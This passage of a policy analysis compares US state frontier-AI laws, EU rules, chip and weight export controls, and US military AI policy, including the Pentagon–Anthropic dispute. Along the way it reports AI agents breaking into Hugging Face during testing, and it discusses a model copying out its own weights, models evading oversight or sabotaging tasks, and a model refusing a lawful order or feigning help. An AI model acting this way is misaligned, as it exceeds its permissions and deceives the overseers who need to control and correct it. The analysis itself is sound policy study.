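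The last kind is the closest these laws come to an explicit rule about alignment. It covers deception even if nobody is injured and no outsider is involved, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it could probably qualify only under this kind. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking rather than their deceptiveness, so the exception for tests would probably not apply. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI or did things it failed to notice. The European deadline depends on the breach itself, so that question doesn't arise there.

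Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. The framework must also cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model and send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

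Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main differences concern enforcement:

| | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who receives the reports | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No |
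| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management and homeland security agency; attorney general | From 2028 |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois ones from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws' definitions are worded almost identically, so together they provide little more evidence about lawmakers' priorities than one law would.

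All three laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", such as the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. This exemption is narrower than the EU's, since a company that sells a model to the Pentagon must still publish a framework for it. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security.

### Do these rules favour alignment?

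The table shows the strongest action that each set of rules attaches to a property.

| Rules | Alignment and control | Robustness | Misuse safeguards | Weight security | Fairness | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight and a way to stop the system | Required, with or without an attacker | Management of foreseeable misuse | Protection against tampering | Checks for bias in data | Yes, from December 2027 |
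| EU code of practice | Tests and mitigation for loss of control | Safeguards must withstand attack | Tests and mitigation for weapons and cyber risks | Detailed measures against criminals and insiders | One possible source of risk | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Published plan; incident reports | – | Published plan for weapons and autonomous cyberattacks | Published plan; incident reports | – | Yes, mainly to disclose |

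The European code gives alignment a bigger role than any of the US presidential orders did. It also requires tests for weapons and cyberattacks much like those in national-security documents. SB 53 is surprisingly similar to Order 14110, whose mandatory testing provisions relied on a defence law. Both cover cyberattacks, the evasion of human control and help with weapons. Lawmakers can therefore cite either public safety or national security to justify including human control.

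Comparing documents from the same months gives the hypothesis more support. In June 2026, Trump's Order 14409 built its testing process around hacking alone, while Illinois passed a law at about the same time that covers AI systems evading control. But in October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for containing agents that act without instructions. These practices are voluntary, but they are more detailed than anything in the state laws.

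The kind of system a rule covers seems to matter at least as much as the rule's framing. The AI Act's high-risk rules concentrate on rights, bias and documentation because they cover tools used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is an exception. Comparing all public-safety rules with all security rules would understate how much attention the rules for frontier models give to control. Order 14409 fits this explanation poorly because it covers frontier models but omits control.

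The three state laws don't require robustness in the absence of an attacker, such as a camera's performance in fog, even though they were clearly written with dangers besides adversaries in mind. The laws address catastrophes, and most ordinary failures are too small to count. The absence of this requirement from a security document is therefore weaker evidence of an exclusive focus on adversaries than it first seemed.

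### Paperwork or safer systems?

A common objection to broad public-safety rules is that they produce documents instead of safer systems, and it applies easily to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it doesn't "prescribe any particular standards". A developer could choose a lenient threshold, run a weak test and honestly publish both without breaking the law.

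Some of this weakness came from compromises lawmakers made with opponents to pass the bill. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the result a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. Illinois brought audits back, but its auditors will check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. They can find that a company broke its promises, but they don't have to judge whether the promises were good enough.

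The European code goes further by barring signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But each company largely sets its own criteria, so the AI Office needs staff who can challenge them. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

Supporters reply that governments can't write good technical requirements until they know more about the risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. The documents also have some legal force, since a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about it.

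Expert opinion also gives this reply some support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in fields from AI safety to discrimination about 27 possible measures. The three that stood out were incident reporting and security information sharing, pre-release outside audits, and pre-release risk assessments. The European code includes versions of all three, though it exempts some models from outside evaluation. SB 53 requires incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but it only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. The survey measured what experts expected to work, so it can't show that any of these measures has made a model safer.

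Better evidence may come from California, which must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents starting in 2027. If the summaries include cases of models deceiving their developers that weren't already public, the reporting rules will have produced useful evidence about alignment. A summary with no incidents would be harder to interpret, because the definition of an incident leaves out most failures that hurt nobody.

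## What do export controls protect?

American export controls on AI mostly protect custody. They govern who may hold or use advanced chips and, on paper until November 2026, who could hold the weights of the most powerful closed models. They set strict requirements for the buildings that house AI systems but very few for the systems themselves. Supporters argue that the controls still help alignment, because a country that is ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. That only works if somebody uses the extra time to be careful, and so far the US government has used little of it that way.

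### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of AI chips need a licence. It first rates the chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any chip rated 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area.

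Export controls also depend on the destination and the end user, and a company's ownership can matter more than its address. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS restated this rule in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

BIS then reviews each application under a published policy, which may set a presumption of approval or denial, and it can attach conditions to a licence. It can also write a *licence exception*, which allows a sale without an application if the buyer and seller meet conditions set in advance. Either set of conditions could require a safety property, since a government that can block a chip sale can also set terms for allowing it.

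### Chips first, then data centres

According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022 because it expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI for weapons design, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. The concern about surveillance was partly about the rights of Chinese citizens, so American security wasn't the only reason for the controls. But in each case the danger was a foreign government using an AI system that worked as intended.

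In October 2024 BIS let foreign data centres apply for approval in advance, so that American companies could ship chips to them without a separate licence each time. In return, the data centres had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure".

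### The Diffusion rule

The *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, appeared a week before Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could mostly keep buying chips for use in those places. China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country got an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027. Companies there could buy far more if they agreed to security conditions, but BIS set their limits about 12 months behind the computing power it thought the most advanced models would need.

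The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold used in Biden's Order 14110. The control covered models trained in other countries on chips under American jurisdiction. Companies from partner countries could hold such weights almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if they met the security conditions. Most other applicants faced a presumption of denial. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through its developer's online service.

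BIS exempted open weights, partly because small research groups use them to study safety. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. The control therefore depended on what a thief would gain rather than on how dangerous the model was. If a company had published the weights of a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, every weaker closed model would have become exempt, even those that could also help make one.

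The security requirements for approved data centres were unusually specific:

- no owners or managers under the influence of China or another embargoed country, and background checks for staff with unescorted access
- no windows in the main server rooms, and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- the US government's strictest cybersecurity standard for commercial cloud services, with a yearly certificate from an outside assessor
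- protection against seizure of the chips or tampering with them, and a record of custody during shipping
- logs of who used the systems, including for fine-tuning
- controlled weights on dedicated devices, with limits on how fast data could leave

The limits on data output were the most relevant to alignment because they applied equally whether a spy, a bribed employee or the model itself was copying the weights. Operators had to cap each interface's output at the rate its legitimate purpose required. If someone could still extract the weights through the interface within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, thoroughly reviewed set of functions. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

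| Requirement | Effect on a human thief | Effect on a model copying out its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and windowless rooms | Strong | None |
| Background checks | Strong against insiders | None |
| Custody of chips in transit | Protects the chips | None |
| Limits on output | Slow the theft | Slow the copying |
| Dedicated devices for weights | Fewer ways in | Fewer ways out |
| Usage logs | Help investigators | Help investigators, unless the model can alter them |

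These measures would do little to stop smaller leaks. With a limit of 63 kilobytes per second, the office agent that leaks contracts could still send out a 100-megabyte folder in under half an hour.

None of these security requirements involves testing whether a model deceives people or resists shutdown. The closest is a requirement to follow the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises operators to monitor a model's behaviour, mainly for signs of tampering or attempts to extract data. A focus on adversaries would explain this gap, but the limits of BIS's legal authority explain it more simply. Congress gave BIS power over exports, and a misaligned model that never leaves the country isn't an export.

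### Repeal and replacement

Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet its main security requirements for data centres and weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Trump administration announced just before the first deadline that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule therefore never forced anyone to guard weights to this standard.

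In January 2026 BIS loosened the chip controls by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review (*BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre company Introl). Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half its shipments to customers for use in the United States. Other conditions concern custody, such as the buyer's physical security and its checks on who uses the chips remotely. The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026), but it doesn't require anyone to test the models that run on the chip.

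The rule of 19 November 2026 dealt with rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network isn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import. Under the new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

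Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H100s. At full capacity, these chips would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model.

The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on weights. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the framework for approved data centres as also deleted. The government no longer has a general export rule for weights, but it can still act against a particular model, as it did earlier in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

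The repeal fits poorly with the hypothesis that a government preoccupied with foreign adversaries will give high priority to the security of model weights. Commercial interests explain it better. Industry and allied governments had protested against the Diffusion rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combines the new restrictions with a commitment to promote American technology worldwide.

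That announcement also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. New authors might have brought new priorities, but BIS's own security requirements had not included tests of a model's conduct, so the change seems to have made little difference for alignment.

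### Tracking the chips

An export licence doesn't help if the buyer passes the chips on. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for location checks on exported chips.

One method uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server. A slow reply, however, might only mean a slow network.

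A government can't tell from a chip's location what the chip is doing. A chip in Malaysia would pass a location check even if a customer in Shanghai were using it remotely, or if it were running a misaligned model. Tracking could do more for alignment if governments ever agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, because each side would want to know where the other's chips were. Such an agreement would need China's cooperation, whereas the American proposals are meant to keep chips away from China.

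Congress may tighten the controls further. In early December 2026 it was considering stricter chip rules in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill on renting chips through the cloud, by 369 votes to 22, Introl reports. The Act covers much of what the November rule covers, but a later administration would find a statute harder to withdraw.

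### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The main argument that export controls help alignment is that they give the leading country time to fix a model's faults. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, so a country that can't get them falls behind, and the leader can delay a model without being overtaken. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since in it a leader that knows how far along its competitors are takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

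The argument works only if the controls lengthen the American lead. There is some evidence that losing chips would hurt Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. But the Asia Society's estimate of the lead shrank by most of a year while chip controls were in force. CAISI estimated a longer lead, so its size is uncertain. The lead might also have been smaller without the controls, and Chinese companies could legally rent the chips until November.

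A lead over China gives an individual American company little room to slow down, because export controls don't hold back its American competitors. If Anthropic delays a model for three months, OpenAI can overtake it even if every Chinese company is a year behind. A national lead therefore helps companies be cautious mainly if they agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

The US government has not made AI companies slow down. Order 14409's review is voluntary, and Trump, citing China, rejected the slowdown that the heads of leading companies called for in September 2026. A longer lead over China might make that refusal harder to defend, but someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything has a reason to keep racing no matter how large the lead is. A company can still pause on its own, though it is hard to credit export controls for that pause when the company's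 nearest competitor is American. Short delays don't require a lead, since Z.ai, which is behind, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

In the Diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security made a different version of the argument, claiming that spreading AI in stages would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. This version doesn't require the leading company to slow down. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software, defenders can fix them before criminals get an equally good model.

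The delay that export controls create is a stronger argument for misuse safeguards than for alignment. A misaligned frontier model can do damage before anyone but its developer has a copy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so delaying the spread of their weights abroad by 12 months would not have prevented the break-in.

### Do controls make cooperation harder?

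Critics argue that China sees export controls as evidence that the United States means to hold it back, which gives it more reason to race and less reason to trust American proposals on safety. In the race model, the controls might increase both the lead and the enmity, which have opposite effects on how much risk the leader takes.

China's safety documents show that the controls have had some effect on its priorities. TC260's first framework had specific measures for coping with export restrictions but none against AI that copies itself. Version 3.0 gave misaligned behaviour much more prominence while most of the chip controls were still in force, so concern about American restrictions evidently didn't prevent Chinese officials from taking up misalignment.

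The effect on Chinese developers could be worse than the effect on Chinese policy. A company with too few chips has to choose between training its next model and testing the current one. Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, so they may well cut voluntary safety tests first. The report about Moonshot covers only how often it releases models, so it doesn't show whether this has happened. Slower releases could also leave more time for testing.

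The legal obstacles to joint research are narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The Diffusion rule exempted published weights, and its security requirements did not restrict the deliberate publication of weights, data or code. Chinese researchers can therefore use safety tools that anyone can download, such as UK AISI's software for control experiments. Work on closed models would have been harder, particularly interpretability research, which usually requires access to the weights. The rule let employees of American and partner-country companies see controlled weights inside the United States without a licence, but this exemption didn't cover a visiting researcher employed by a Chinese university. The rule's repeal removed that barrier, though companies have their own reasons to keep their weights secret.

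The November rule creates a more practical obstacle. Its threshold depends on how much computing power a data centre provides and where the customer has its headquarters. It exempts some commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users. A Chinese laboratory renting 1,000 H100s for alignment experiments would apparently need a licensed supplier, just as it would to train a commercial chatbot. An exemption for safety research would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train commercial models and some alignment methods make models more useful.

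Cooperation between Chinese and American researchers has survived export controls so far. Four years after the first chip controls, Zhou Bowen and leading American researchers worked together on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But a shared research agenda doesn't require either side to give the other chips or weights.

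## What does the US military mean by a safe AI system?

Under current US military policy, a safe AI system works reliably, pursues the objectives its operators set, and lets the government monitor and correct it. Officials rarely use the word "alignment", and in their approach the law and the chain of command determine which objectives are acceptable. The hardest test of this approach so far has been the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

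### The 2020 principles

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of a board of outside experts:

- **Responsible.** People use judgement and care, and they remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** Staff understand how a system works, and others can audit its methods and data.
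- **Reliable.** Each system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable.** Engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

All five principles apply whether or not there is an adversary. A drone that wandered off course because of a programming mistake would breach the last principle as clearly as one an enemy had hacked. The principles set no tests or thresholds, but they show that a defence ministry can include fairness and the avoidance of unintended behaviour in its idea of safety.

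### "Imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, took a different approach in a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth may not have meant "imperfect alignment" in the AI sense. The sentence is in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. Elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to agreement with the AI Action Plan and with the memo's own directives, so the phrase might mean offices that haven't fully agreed with one another. If he did mean AI alignment, the sentence would be the plainest support for the hypothesis in any official American document, because it would show an official openly trading alignment for speed.

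The instructions in the memo are better evidence, and they favour speed on either reading:

- AI suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models.
- The department must eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
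- Officials must report on how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. None of these measures counts failures.

Hegseth seems to have counted testing itself among the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he could have meant obstacles that hold up testing. A month may be long enough for automated tests, which can run thousands of tasks a day, but it is short for trials with troops and equipment. Khlaaf and Myers West warned that AI developers' looser methods would displace military safety engineering, and waiving tests to keep up with commercial releases comes close to that.

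Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", saying he was replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that made their answers less truthful, and to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. It also had to use only models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to add "any lawful use" terms to its AI contracts within 180 days. Officials had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The memo doesn't mention the 2020 principles, but this instruction is broad enough to cover them.

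A good benchmark for objectivity could help with alignment. A model that produces the answers commanders want, even when they are false, is dangerous in a war. Testing for truthfulness might reveal this problem, which testing only for progressive politics would miss.

### The definitions in NSPM-11

Five months later Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with NSPM-11, a memorandum to the defence and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), to give NSPM-11 its title, requires agencies to assure that every AI system they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each of those terms, along with AI security:

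| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Needs an adversary? | Closest 2020 principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | No | Reliable |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions | No | Reliable |
| Steerability | People can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives | No | None |
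| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it as needed | No | Governable |
| AI security | Protective measures keep it confidential, intact and available | Usually | Reliable, in part |

These definitions suggest that security officials think about more than attackers. Robustness in the AI Action Plan's research programme meant resistance to attack, whereas here it would include how well a camera works in fog. NSPM-11's definition of incident response also covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks. Nothing has replaced the "equitable" principle except a ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias", so fairness has become a lower priority here too.

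NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on technologies that enable the first four properties. NSM-25 had named robustness, reliability and "AI safety". The new list drops the broad term "AI safety" and adds steerability and controllability, which are narrower but easier to turn into a research programme. Much alignment research would qualify, including work on how a model's internal processes produce its behaviour. The memorandum sets no threshold for how steerable a system has to be. The research mandate also depends on funding from Congress.

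Steerability is part of alignment because people can't align a system they can't steer. But steerability doesn't restrict the system's objectives, so a system that readily helped its operators commit a crime would still be perfectly steerable. Alignment also covers how a system tends to behave after people have steered it, which steerability leaves out. Controllability is supposed to protect against a model that behaves well only in tests, but this depends on someone monitoring the model in the field and noticing when it misbehaves.

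### No off switch for the company

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The grammar leaves unclear whether the exception for approval covers only modifications or everything on the list. On the narrower reading, a company may not even keep the ability to disable a system. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, uses the looser reading, in which a company may disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval.

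The clause has a good safety reason behind it, because testers approve a particular version of a model and a silent change could make their results worthless. An enemy who broke into the company could also use any off switch it kept. The drawback is that the policy makes the model controllable only by the government. If a developer discovered after delivery that its model was sabotaging some of its tasks, it could warn the Pentagon but couldn't withdraw the model on its own authority.

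To enforce the clause, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. NSPM-11 doesn't name Anthropic, but the clause addresses the fear the Pentagon had expressed about the company three months earlier.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

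For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has only a limited monitor that can't block anything and whose results Anthropic can't see. Its usage policy was also looser. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

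In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential.

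Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and said the two sides were "very close".

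### What each side argued

For practical reasons, Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, that a mistake could be grave, and that a model doing surveillance might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued on moral and political grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws, and Amodei wrote that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

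Anthropic's practical concerns can easily be stated in the terms that NSPM-11 later adopted. A system that collects more than its user intended has a steerability problem, and one that fails in unfamiliar combat isn't robust. The Pentagon's vocabulary therefore doesn't rule out these concerns. The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether Claude was ready.

Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no company would hold "veto power" over the department. Michael added a security argument in his memo, calling Claude a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party that might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He later pointed to two episodes. In December 2025, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive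 questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The telephone call is the Pentagon's best example, because no commander could sensibly plan around a supplier who might not answer. The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude is much weaker, because Anthropic can't access a model once it has delivered it. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model.

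The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* similarly describes the Pentagon as holding that the department, not a private company, must decide which tasks its AI tools can safely perform.

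### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results, largely because the laws describe different threats.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which grew out of a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
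| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted on the refused contract term, not on speech |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The appeals court had already declined to suspend the designation in April. It compared financial harm to "a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

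The September ruling matters most for alignment. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door into Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

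On this reading, a developer's alignment training can be the supply-chain risk. Government lawyers made the same argument in California, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". This is the clearest case in American policy of a security framing that treats alignment work as a suspected threat instead of a protection. It is uncertain how widely this reasoning applies. It could cover every developer, since all of them shape their models through training, but the Pentagon acted only against the company that refused its terms.

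Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same law and concluded that it covers subversion and deceit but not a supplier's open enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to make the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being designated a threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key places when Congress's own words described different threats.

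Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among those who supported the request, partly because they said Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably do so. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

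The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. By April 2026 the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with the company. But in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

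The Pentagon already had a policy on one of the two disputed uses. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own before the department develops or fields them. The 2023 version requires AI in such weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles.

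NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. The new version was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It isn't clear whether Hegseth has issued it. If he has, its wording on human judgement and testing will show whether the January memo's preference for speed extends to weapons.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) pointed out in July. If an officer switches on a drone that then chooses its own targets for six hours, Parnell could say that a person was involved, while Anthropic could call it lethal autonomous warfare, and both could be using the words sensibly. Congress may step in, since *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association,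 2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

### A model that refuses a lawful order

Suppose an officer asks a model to plan a strike on an electricity substation. Military lawyers have approved the strike, but the substation also supplies a hospital, and the model judges that too many patients would die. The model could refuse openly, pretend to help while producing a plan that will fail, or plan the strike as asked.

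| What the model does | Steerability | Controllability | Anthropic's usage policy | Wider ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | Poor, unless the government wants such refusals or can train them away | Good, because the officer can see the refusal and turn to someone else | Permits the request, so the refusal is the model's own | Good if the model is right about the hospital, a costly error if it is wrong |
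| Pretends to help | Poor | Poor, unless someone detects the deception | Permits the request | Poor on most views, because it deceives the people responsible |
| Complies | Good | Good | Permits the request | Poor if the harm really is excessive |

The usage policy doesn't forbid this order, because a person decides on the strike. It would have forbidden the officer from asking Claude to choose and attack targets without human approval. But Claude might have complied anyway, and Anthropic would not have known. The policy limits what the customer may do, but Claude's refusals come from its training, so Claude could also refuse a request that the policy allows.

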